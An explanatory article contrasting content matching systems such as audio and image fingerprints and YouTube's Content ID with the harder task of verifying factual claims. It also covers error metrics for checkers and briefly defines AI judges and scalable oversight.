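# Matching Known Content, Verifying Truth, and the Limits of Automated AI Oversight

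## What is the difference between matching a known item and verifying a claim?

Automated checking is the use of software to decide whether an item passes a test, such as whether a video repeats a copyrighted recording, whether a sentence in a news story is true, or whether a program written by an AI system does its job. The term covers two operations. Matching means deciding whether an item is the same as, or close enough to, a stored reference, which can be an item, answer or record. Verification means deciding whether a claim is true or a piece of work is correct, and often no reference exists that could settle it. Large platforms automated matching years ago. It is harder to say how much verification people can hand over to software, and the question is more pressing now that AI systems produce more text and code than people can read.

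Two yes-or-no questions show the difference. A record company wants to know whether a newly uploaded video contains a given song, and an editor wants to know whether the statement "unemployment fell last year" is true.

### Finding the song

To identify the song, software computes a fingerprint from the video's soundtrack, which is a short code designed so that near-copies of a recording get similar codes. The software then compares this code with the codes of recordings in a database. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on audio fingerprinting, describes the task as matching an unknown clip against known reference recordings. YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in uploads, is a system of this kind.

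The formal version is short. Let R be the store of references, d a measure of distance between two items, and t a threshold. The system flags a new item x if

some r in R has d(x, r) ≤ t,

and otherwise lets x pass. Computer scientists know this as the near-neighbour problem. In the form that *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (2019) gives, the program must return a stored point within the chosen radius of the query, if there is one. *Reverse Nearest Neighbors Search in High Dimensions using Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2010) also states a yes-or-no form, which is easy to picture: draw a ball of radius t around every stored point, and answer yes if the query falls inside any of them.

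Many image fingerprints are strings of bits, and the distance between two of them is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. If the fingerprints have 64 bits and t is 3, a re-saved copy of a stored photograph might differ from the original in two positions, and the system would flag it. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) explains that fingerprints of unrelated images should agree on any one bit about half the time. An unrelated photograph should therefore differ from the original in about 32 positions. Raising t catches more heavily altered copies but also flags more unrelated images.

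A larger store also makes mistaken matches more likely, because each new item is compared with more stored items. If each of n independent comparisons has probability p of producing a mistaken match, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly n × p when that product is small. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, say that a service holding millions of items needs p to be one in ten million or lower. Even at one in ten million, with a million items in store, nearly one new item in ten would match an unrelated item.

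Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same song. Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, separate a search for the exact recording from a search for its versions, such as covers, remixes and live takes. A video of a wedding band playing the song contains it in one sense and lacks it in the other. But people make that decision in advance, when they choose R, d and t. After that the program has nothing left to interpret, and two people who run the same comparison on the same codes get the same answer. (Whether the uploader had permission to use the song is a separate question, which a match leaves open.)

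### Checking the sentence

The editor's question has no such setup, so someone has to work out what the sentence means before looking for evidence. Even if the speaker means the official US unemployment rate and is speaking in early December 2026, "last year" could mean the calendar year 2025 or the past twelve months. If it means 2025, the sentence is wrong because unemployment rose. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official monthly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 4.1 percent for December 2024 and 4.4 percent for December 2025. If it means the past twelve months, unemployment fell. The Bureau put the rate for October 2026 at 4.1 percent. It has no figure for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped that month's survey, but the rates for September and November 2025 were 4.4 and 4.5 percent.

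Other readings are possible. The rate for Hispanic workers fell from 5.1 to 4.9 percent during 2025, while the overall rate rose. The bureau also defines unemployment more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Apart from people awaiting recall from a layoff, it counts only those who had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. In December 2025, this definition excluded 6.2 million people who wanted a job but had not been looking or could not have started one. A speaker who has those people in mind is making a different claim, which cannot be checked against the headline rate.

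*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into steps. The system picks out a claim that needs checking, retrieves evidence for or against it, and predicts a verdict, ideally with a justification that a reader can follow. A common set of verdicts, also used in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), is supported, refuted and not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system often doesn't assess the evidence itself, so it can mark a claim as supported when the source it agrees with is wrong.

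A checker verifying a claim has no fixed set of sources to search. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, list earlier speeches, debates, legislation and published figures among the things a human fact-checker has to go through. The checker must then weigh the evidence. In a 2020 debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact, the fact-checking organisation, rated this false. It put Trump's own gain at about 450,000 before the pandemic, and credited Obama and Biden with 916,000 by counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession, which it argued was the fairest comparison. A person had to choose that starting month and defend the choice, because the employment figures didn't determine it. Guo and colleagues note that such a check can take a professional several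 hours or days.

Some sentences can't be verified. "I woke up at 7 am today" is a factual claim, but nobody can collect the evidence to check it, and "cubist art is beautiful" is an opinion.

Social media companies also use classification, which is neither matching nor verification. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach contrast matching with classification, in which software assigns new content with no earlier version in a database to a category such as spam or hate speech. First Draft's *AI won’t solve the problem of moderating audiovisual media* makes the same distinction and calls classification "predictive" technology. A classifier relies on patterns in examples that people have labelled, so it can handle a new post, but it does not check whether the post is true. Some early fact-checking programs classified claims by their wording alone, and Guo and colleagues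 object that such programs miss well-presented misinformation.

### A checking rule can stand in for a reference

Software can reliably check some answers that nobody has stored, although these two examples might suggest otherwise. Suppose someone is asked for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,051. They could try the primes in order and succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Or they might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Either way, the person checking the answer can multiply 83 by 97 and see whether the result is 8,051, without an answer sheet or any knowledge of how the factors were found.

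The saving is slight with numbers this small but enormous with large enough ones. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. RSA encryption is the standard example. A sudoku grid is also easier to check than to solve, though the difference is smaller. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are easier to check than to find too, because a program called a proof checker can test every step against the rules of logic, even if nobody has proved the result before.

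A checker may therefore have a stored reference, as with the song. It may instead have a checking rule, a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer is right, as with the factors. Or it may have neither, as with the editor. Reliable automation is plausible in the first two cases, and in the second it is plausible even for entirely new answers.

A task can move between these positions when people do some of the work ahead of time. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, where anyone with the answer key can trivially check a proposed answer. A good set of tests does a similar job for code, largely to spare people the tedious work of reading the program. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates these two cases much as this section does, noting that a coding task may come with its own tests,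 while the mathematics problem needs a correct answer supplied from outside.

Material prepared in advance, such as a list or a set of tests, sometimes makes only part of the checking easier. Wei observes that a list of famous players helps only partly with the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A name on the list passes, but a name missing from it may belong to an obscure player or to nobody. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Checking can also take longer than producing the work, as when someone fact-checks every statement in an essay.

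A program can also check the unemployment claim if it is rewritten as "the official US rate for December 2025, as published in January 2026, was lower than the rate for December 2024". The program then only has to look up two numbers and compare them. Rewriting the claim was the hard part, because it meant settling the country, the measure, the dates and the source.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

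Any checker will make both false positives, where it flags something that should have passed, and false negatives, where it fails to flag something it should have. The invented counts below describe a checker that reviewed 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and tried to flag the false ones.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Checker passes it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
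| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 flagged true claims are false positives, and the 20 unflagged false claims are false negatives. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94 percent. That is only four percentage points better than a program that passed every claim, which would score 90 percent.

Several other measures guard against this.

- Precision is the share of flags that were right: 80 / 120, or 67 percent.
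- Recall is the share of false claims that the checker caught: 80 / 100, or 80 percent.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. It sits closer to the lower of the two, so a checker cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. When there are more than two verdicts, researchers often compute F1 for each verdict and take the average, under the name macro-F1.
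- Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on each group. The checker was right about 80 percent of the false claims and 95.6 percent of the true ones, so it scores 87.8 percent. The program that passes everything gets 50.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce. The checker flags 12 percent of claims as false, and the correct labels mark 10 percent as false. If the two were unrelated, both verdicts would be "false" for 1.2 percent of claims and "true" for 79.2 percent, for a chance agreement of 80.4 percent. Actual agreement was 94 percent. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two graders when nobody knows the right answers, but a high kappa can then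 be misleading, because two graders who make the same mistakes will agree very well.

A checker's precision depends heavily on how common its target is. If only 10 of 1,000 claims are false, the same checker still catches eight of the ten and flags true claims at the same rate as before, which now means 44 of them. Its precision drops from 67 percent to 15 percent, while its recall and balanced accuracy don't change.

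### AI judges and oversight

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, used to grade or check a model's output. Sometimes the judge receives a reference answer, one known or believed to be correct, to compare with the output. This makes the task closer to matching, but the judge must still recognise that "a quarter" and "25 percent" are the same answer, which it can't do by counting differing bits. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the problem itself or search for evidence, and it may simply favour an answer that looks right. Its verdicts can be wrong in either case, so researchers score judges with the measures above, usually against labels from human experts.

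Oversight means checking what an AI system produces or does to find and correct errors and misconduct. The overseer may be a person, an ordinary program or an AI judge, and it may have to examine a long series of actions on a computer as well as a written answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervises a more capable system. This is at least possible, since a person who could never find the factors of a very large number can still check two candidates by multiplying them. An overseer with no checking rule and no reference must rely on its own judgement, and a weaker overseer may lack the skill to notice the fault.

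## How do fingerprint systems recognise copies, and what does a match leave undecided?

A fingerprint has to match even after someone shrinks a picture or records a song in a noisy bar, so fingerprint software works from what a person would see or hear. Computers normally identify files with codes such as MD5, which are computed from a file's exact bytes, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated code.

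### Recognising a recording

The Shazam service names a song from a few seconds of sound picked up by a phone. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) explains how it does so.

The software makes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. It then keeps only the time and frequency of each peak, a point with more energy than all its neighbours, and discards how loud the peak was. This leaves a scatter of dots that Wang calls a constellation map. Background chatter adds some dots and hides others, but a strong peak in the original usually remains a peak after a phone has compressed the sound or a loudspeaker has changed the balance of bass and treble.

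A single dot is a poor search term because it matches too much. If the software sorts frequencies into 1,024 bands, each dot carries only 10 bits of information, and a large database holds huge numbers of dots in every band. So the software pairs each dot with several others nearby and records a code for each pair, made up of the two frequencies and the time between them. At 10 bits per number, the code has 30 bits and is about a million times more specific than a single dot. The code doesn't depend on where the pair occurs in the song, so a clip from the middle produces the same codes as that part of the full track. With each code, the database stores the track's name and the time at which the pair begins.

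Pairs are more fragile than dots, because a pair survives only if both its dots do. If each dot has a 30 percent chance of surviving the noise, a given pair has a 9 percent chance. But if the software pairs each dot with ten others, the chance that the dot and at least one of its partners survive is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 29 percent, almost the same as for a single dot. Wang estimated that ten pairs per dot would take about ten times the storage and make the search about 10,000 times faster.

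Some codes from the clip will turn up in the wrong songs by chance, so the last step is to check the timing. For each code that the clip shares with a stored track, the software subtracts the time in the clip from the time in the track. Suppose the phone began recording 62 seconds into a song. A code found 1.2 seconds into the clip will appear 63.2 seconds into the track, and one found at 4.5 seconds will appear at 66.5. Both differences are 62 seconds. In an unrelated track the differences are scattered. Each track's score is the largest number of shared codes with the same difference.

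Someone still has to choose the score that counts as a match. Wang collected the scores of wrong tracks, estimated how high the best wrong score would be in a database of a given size, and set the threshold to keep false positives at an acceptable rate, such as 0.1 or 0.01 percent. This accounts for accidental matches becoming more common as the database grows.

The method works even with a lot of noise. Wang mixed sound recorded in a pub into clips of popular music and searched for them among 10,000 tracks. The system recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise had about eight times the power of the music, and half of the 5-second clips when the noise had about twice the power. A 15-second clip could give a reliable match even if only 1 or 2 percent of its codes had survived.

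The software recognises a specific recording. Wang did not expect it to recognise live performances, and found that it could pick the right one out of several performances by the same artist that a listener could hardly tell apart. It did match a few artists in concert, but Wang thought they were probably lip-synching. When users reported false positives, the matches often turned out to be correct, because one song contained a sample of the other or was plagiarised from it. The software had detected the same sound in both songs, but a person had to work out why it was there.

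### Recognising an image

PDQ is an image fingerprint that Facebook, now Meta, uses to find copies of harmful pictures. The company released the code publicly in 2019, along with a version for video. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that the fingerprints let companies compare files without having the original images.

The programmer's notes in pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), an independent version of the software, set out the steps:

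1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Smooth it and reduce it further, to a grid of 64 by 64.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keep 256 numbers that measure the broadest patterns. Fine detail disappears at this point.
4. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the rest.

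The result is a 256-bit code that records roughly where the picture is light and dark. Because the median splits the numbers in half, a normal image gives 128 ones and 128 zeros. The distance between two such codes is therefore always even, since every position where the first code has a 1 and the second a 0 needs another position with the reverse.

Meta's documentation, quoted on pkg.go.dev, treats two images as a match if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the limit as 30. For images of reasonable quality, the two limits have the same effect because the codes can't differ in exactly 31 bits. Meta's documentation also recommends discarding codes from images that score 49 or less out of 100 for quality, because a nearly blank picture has too few features to produce a reliable code.

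Dalins and colleagues, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from real child-exploitation investigations. They altered each image and measured how much its code changed. Converting the file format left the code unchanged for about 95 percent of the images, and 99.96 percent stayed within the threshold for a match. Copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side almost always matched, but very small thumbnails often did not. PDQ also did much worse when an alteration changed the picture itself, such as by cropping or covering part of it, and people can exploit this to avoid detection. A platform can respond by storing extra codes for each image or raising the threshold, but Dalins and colleagues warn that both make false positives more likely.

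### How often do unrelated images match?

If PDQ codes were random strings of bits, accidental matches would practically never happen. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. The number that lie within 31 bits of a given code is the number of ways to choose up to 31 positions out of 256 and flip them. The probability of a match is therefore

[C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸,

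where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions. This is about one in 10³⁷. The requirement that each code has 128 ones changes it only a little, to about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. If a platform compared ten billion new images with ten million stored codes, it would make 10¹⁷ comparisons and could expect about 10⁻²⁰ accidental matches.

Many photographs, however, share a broad layout, such as a bright sky at the top or a face in the middle, and images with the same layout get similar codes. The experiments in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* included about 50 million comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of photographs. The mean distance between PDQ codes was 128 bits, the same as for random codes, and the distances were only slightly more spread out.

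The closest of the 50 million pairs was 10 bits apart, a distance that random codes would produce about once in 10⁶⁰ comparisons. That pair may not have been a false match, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates and two near-copies could have remained in the collection. Their later comparisons are more informative. They altered 250,000 of the photographs in seven ways and compared 12.5 million pairs for each alteration. If the codes were random, the closest pair in each set should be about 85 bits apart. For five of the alterations, the closest pairs were 64 to 76 bits apart. For the other two, they were 52 and 54 bits apart, because the researchers had added the same watermark or the same black border to every image, which made unrelated pictures more alike. None of these pairs came within 31 bits. Accidental matches in PDQ therefore seem to be rare, but much less rare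 than the random-code calculation implies.

Other fingerprints have done worse on images that resemble one another. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find known child-abuse images among photographs being uploaded to iCloud. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, but the software is still on its devices. If NeuralHash's 96-bit codes were random, it would take about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images before two were likely to share a code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several pairs of different images with identical codes among about 65,000 ordinary, unaltered photographs of faces.

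A collection of 65,000 images contains about two billion pairs, so these coincidences occurred at a rate of very roughly one in a billion comparisons. If the same rate applied to a store of a million similar face photographs, roughly one new face photograph in a thousand would match one of them by accident. Apple planned to wait until an account had produced several matches before anyone looked at the pictures. This defends well against isolated accidents, but presumably less well if a person's photographs all resemble one another.

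Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprint for the same purpose, and found different images with very similar codes after computing between about 25,000 and 131,000 codes, depending on the threshold. The European Commission had reported in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, which did not explain how he arrived at it. Their experiments don't give a false-positive rate for everyday use, because they used celebrity faces, which don't represent typical uploads or lists of illegal images. But the results make it hard to rely on a rate that nobody has measured on realistic pictures.

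### Lists of known illegal material

PhotoDNA is widely used nonetheless. Hundreds of technology companies use it to compare pictures with lists of fingerprints of known material. So does the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects reports of child-abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a similar shared database for terrorist content. The database accepts both exact codes, such as MD5, and codes that tolerate small changes, such as PDQ and PhotoDNA.

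These lists spare police officers and moderators from having to look again at distressing pictures that a colleague has already classified. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of such repeat exposures a year in Australian law enforcement. The lists also help after an attack, when supporters upload the same footage many times with small changes, as they did after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings.

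How much a match settles depends on the material. A picture of child sexual abuse is illegal almost wherever it appears, so little is left to decide once a reviewer has confirmed the match. But a terrorist group's video may also appear in a news report or a historian's lecture. According to GIFCT's *Insight* (2023), a match flags the content for review, and each company then applies its own policies. One company may remove a clip that another allows.

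No list can identify material that nobody has seen before. A person must first find each new image, decide that it belongs on the list and add its fingerprint. If that decision is wrong, every company that uses the list may repeat the mistake.

### Content ID and its statistics

YouTube's Content ID applies the same approach to copyright. Record companies, film studios and other approved rightsholders supply reference files, from which YouTube computes fingerprints. The system scans uploaded videos for matching passages and automatically makes a claim for the rightsholder, who has chosen in advance what the claim will do. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim can block the video, run advertisements on it or only track its audience, and the effect can vary by country. The system also checks older videos when a rightsholder adds a new reference.

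For music, Content ID can match a recording or a melody. A recording match finds the same recorded sound, much as Shazam does. A melody match compares the tune, so it can also find other performances of the song. Both are useful because a song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and another in the recording. A wedding band that posts its own cover has used the composition without copying anyone's recording. But a pianist who plays a Beethoven sonata plays the same notes as every commercial recording of it, and nobody owns those notes. The software has to allow for some variation in performance, and YouTube acknowledges that a system looking for altered copies must not match works that are only similar.

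*YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that claims rose 14 percent from the year before. Uploaders disputed few of these claims and won more than half of the disputes. In 2024, they disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. More than 65 percent of that year's disputes ended in the uploader's favour. YouTube gives exact counts for claims made between July and December 2023.

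| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes that succeeded | 2,775,188 | 66.4% of disputes |
| Appeals | 179,008 | |
| Appeals that succeeded | 97,175 | 54.3% of appeals |
| Appeals that ended with the video's removal | 13,486 | 7.5% of appeals |

(Slightly more than half of the appeals came from uploaders whose videos had been blocked and who skipped the dispute stage. The rest followed a failed dispute.)

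The dispute rate in the second row, less than half a percent, can't be read as an error rate, because uploaders dispute a claim only if they notice it, think it is wrong and consider it worth contesting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has long criticised Content ID, also rejects that reading. Many people won't bother to dispute a claim if their video stays online and was never going to earn money. Others are afraid to, because a dispute that goes far enough can end in a formal removal request and a copyright strike, and three strikes within 90 days can lead to the loss of a channel. EFF interviewed established video makers who avoided challenging claims for this reason, or who re-edited lawful videos until the claims went away. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show why people may leave a claim undisputed even when they think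 it is wrong.

If 5 percent of the undisputed claims in the table were wrong, there would be about 50 million wrong claims in six months, and every figure in the table would be the same.

A claim may have been correct even if the uploader disputes it successfully. The claimant reviews the dispute first, and YouTube counts it as a success for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. A company may drop a valid claim because the video earns too little to justify an argument. Disputes also leave out false negatives, because an uploader whose copy went unnoticed has no claim to dispute.

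Rightsholders can claim a YouTube video by hand if the automated system has missed it. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97 percent of these manual claims and 0.42 percent of automated ones. YouTube attributes the lower rate for automated claims to years spent tuning the system. That may be so, but manual claims are also likely to involve harder cases, such as brief excerpts, about which people disagree more.

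### An audit from outside

Measuring errors requires uploading videos whose correct treatment is already known. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand such videos, containing different types of copyrighted work, and kept them private. They found that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate of 45 percent (flagging videos it should have left alone) and an under-enforcement rate of 45 percent (missing videos it should have flagged).

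If each rate is a share of the relevant group of test videos, the system handled 55 percent of each group correctly, giving it a balanced accuracy of 55 percent. Random guessing would score 50. This result is compatible with the better performance of audio fingerprints in tests like Wang's, because the two results measure different things. Wang counted a match as correct if the software named the right recording. In the audit, a flag was correct only if there was a legitimate copyright claim on the video. Software can identify a recording perfectly and still produce a wrongful claim if the person who registered the recording as a reference doesn't own it.

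Bechtold and colleagues describe Content ID's technology as advanced and blame the over-enforcement they found on copyright trolls, people who claim rights they don't have. They attribute the differences in treatment between large and small record companies mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

The 45 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the 2.5 billion claims of 2025, because the researchers chose videos to test different types of work, and ordinary uploads may contain a very different mixture. If most claims on a platform concern current songs from major labels, the share of wrongful claims could be much lower, for the same reason that a checker's precision changes when its target becomes more or less common. The audit does show that errors can be frequent on some kinds of material even when fewer than 1 percent of claims are disputed.

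### Whose recording is it?

Missing references account for part of the under-enforcement. Content ID can't find copies of a song that isn't in its database, and YouTube gives access only to rightsholders with a substantial body of work that people often upload. TorrentFreak reports that 7,703 rightsholders had access in 2024 and 4,564 used it. By comparison, more than 300,000 people asked for removals through a public web form. Bechtold and colleagues found that major labels used the system more effectively than independent labels, and that it enforced the major labels' rights better as a result.

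YouTube limits how many rightsholders can use Content ID because one bad reference file can lead to claims on thousands of videos, while a bad request through the web form affects only a few. The form, which is open to everybody, also attracts more abuse. In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected about 6 percent of the removal requests made through it as likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate of attempted abuse in its restricted removal tools. If YouTube admitted more rightsholders, Content ID would miss fewer copies but probably make more wrongful claims. Better fingerprints wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because it depends on who may add reference files.

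False ownership data can come from honest mistakes. A news channel once supplied its broadcasts as references, including footage of a Mars rover that NASA had placed in the public domain. Content ID then claimed other people's videos of the rover, and even NASA's own. Similarly, a talk show that includes a clip from a new film can lead to a claim on the film-maker's official upload. The matches are correct in such cases, but the claims are wrong because whoever supplied the file doesn't have exclusive rights to everything in it. YouTube staff look for suspicious references and remove them, which also releases the claims that depend on them.

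Other false claims are harder to excuse. In October 2026, Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song, which Shokin had posted five years earlier. YouTube took the video down, put a strike on her channel and rejected two appeals. The company withdrew its claim within minutes of an email from a journalist. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes an automated takedown request, so Content ID may not have been involved. But accurate matching would not have helped Shokin, because comparing sounds can't establish who made a recording unless the ownership records attached to them are true.

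The folk song also shows why dates matter. Shokin could own the recording even though nobody owns the tune. Copyright on recordings also expires, after periods that differ between countries, so the same video may be lawful in one country and infringing in another. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID fails to account for these differences. It could do so, since claims can already have different effects in different countries, but someone has to supply the right dates and apply the right law, because neither can be found in the sound itself.

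### Fair use

An uploader can also legally copy a work that someone else owns, for instance under a licence. EFF points out that Content ID matches both licensed and unlicensed music, because the comparison does not include private agreements.

Fair use, a doctrine in American law, permits some copying without the owner's consent, typically for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. Fingerprinting software can roughly estimate how much the user took, but it cannot measure the other three factors, and no formula combines the four into a verdict.

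In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a video of a panel discussion about how experts establish that two songs are similar. The speakers had appeared on opposite sides of a lawsuit over the song "Blurred Lines", and the video included excerpts from the songs. Content ID accurately matched the excerpts and flagged the video. The school's copyright specialists were confident that the video was lawful, but they couldn't work out whether the school would lose its channel if it contested the copyright claims and lost. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

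According to EFF, reviewers and teachers who make videos often choose the shortest excerpt of a song or film over the one that best illustrates their point, because the software is less likely to match a short excerpt. The law does consider length, but length alone doesn't determine whether a use is fair.

YouTube says that it is not a court and can't determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a valid licence. It passes the dispute to the claimant, who has an interest in the outcome. If the claimant insists and has the video removed, the uploader can send a counter notification, a legal request to restore it. The claimant then has ten business days to show that it has begun legal action. Of the counter notifications that YouTube counted at the end of the dispute process for claims from the second half of 2023, fewer than 1 percent led to a lawsuit, so almost none of those disputes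 reached a judge.

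## Why does a factual claim have no fixed reference?

A fingerprint system has its reference before a new video arrives, but people can rarely prepare one for a factual claim. The claim may be ambiguous, the evidence may be missing or not yet published, the sources may conflict, and the correct verdict may change over time. Even if everyone accepts the evidence, the verdict may depend on a value judgement or on how misleading a statement must be to count as false.

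### Ambiguous claims

In a 2014 column, the American politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact and Snopes, later used the column to check a claim that Carson wanted to strip illegal immigrants of citizenship if they were caught voting. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact argued that the word could cover any American and rated the claim mostly false (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*).

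Even a date can be ambiguous. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975". The Japanese company Lawson, Inc. dates from 1975, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. A program could store either date, and its verdict would depend on which one it stored.

### Missing evidence

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people shared a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the vaccine. News organisations would probably have reported this if it had been true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that sharks would not be killed. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) use this example in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* to argue that refuting a new falsehood often takes counter-evidence that doesn't exist while the falsehood is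 spreading. Fact-checkers create that evidence when they publish their own article, which is too late for a program that has to judge the claim when it is new.

PolitiFact refuted the shark claim by finding that people believed it because they wrongly assumed the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A list of vaccine ingredients doesn't mention sharks, so it is evidence against the claim only for a checker who knows that the claim depends on squalene. A program that searches using only the words of the claim would need a particular document to determine that the claim is false, but it couldn't identify that document as relevant without first determining that the claim misrepresents it.

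The same difficulty arose with a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. An accurate report of a gas protest contradicts the claim only if both describe the same event.

Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images or scam websites, and sorted the other 75 by how the fact-checker had refuted them.

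| How the fact-checker refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning or reading of a source was wrong | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted the claim | 20 |
| Traced the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Reported that no trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 |

A search for direct contradiction could therefore have worked for only 27 percent of the claims. In 49 cases, the fact-checker had to connect the evidence with the claimant's own source or reasoning. The share may differ for ordinary factual errors, because professionals had chosen these claims as worth checking. The argument applies mainly to programs that search using only the claim's wording. An AI agent that can browse the web might trace a rumour to its origin, as a journalist does, but it would still have to recognise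 that origin.

Researchers can miss the problem if they test programs on old claims, because the web now contains the fact-checkers' articles. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a large test collection that supplies search results with each claim. About 70 percent came with material that revealed the fact-checkers' conclusion, and programs trained on the collection relied on that material.

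Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim never becomes available. Fact-checkers who checked a claim that 90 percent of rural women in Morocco were illiterate found no comparable statistics. They rejected the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old report. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams on four continents and found that government information in some countries was unavailable, hard to obtain or out of date.

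A search may find only bad evidence. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge news articles within 48 hours of publication. Participants encouraged to search online were 19 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another experiment, participants rated a false article before and after searching. Of those who had recognised it as false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to "true", while 5.8 percent of those who had believed it made the opposite change.

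The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. It was almost as large three to six months after publication, so delay can't be the whole explanation. Reliable publishers never examine most false stories, and the only pages about such a story may be ones that repeat it. Professionals might search better than these participants, who were members of the public, but would face the same shortage of good sources.

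### Conflicting sources and changing verdicts

Human annotators for SciFact, a collection of labelled scientific claims, marked the sentence "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported by a Swedish study. The study compared 1,577 postmenopausal women who had breast cancer with 1,513 women from the general population, and found no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the CHEK2 gene. Yet geneticists generally regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene, because certain rare variants raise the risk. The study included one of these variants and estimated that it roughly doubled the odds of cancer, but so few women carried it that the result was uncertain. A checker who read only this study could therefore approve a sentence that they would reject after reading more widely.

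Counting the sources on each side won't resolve such conflicts, because many sources repeat one another. Glockner and colleagues manually checked the search results for 100 false claims in MultiFC and found apparent support for 40 of them. For 35 of the 40, the support was itself misinformation. The other five had become true since they were made.

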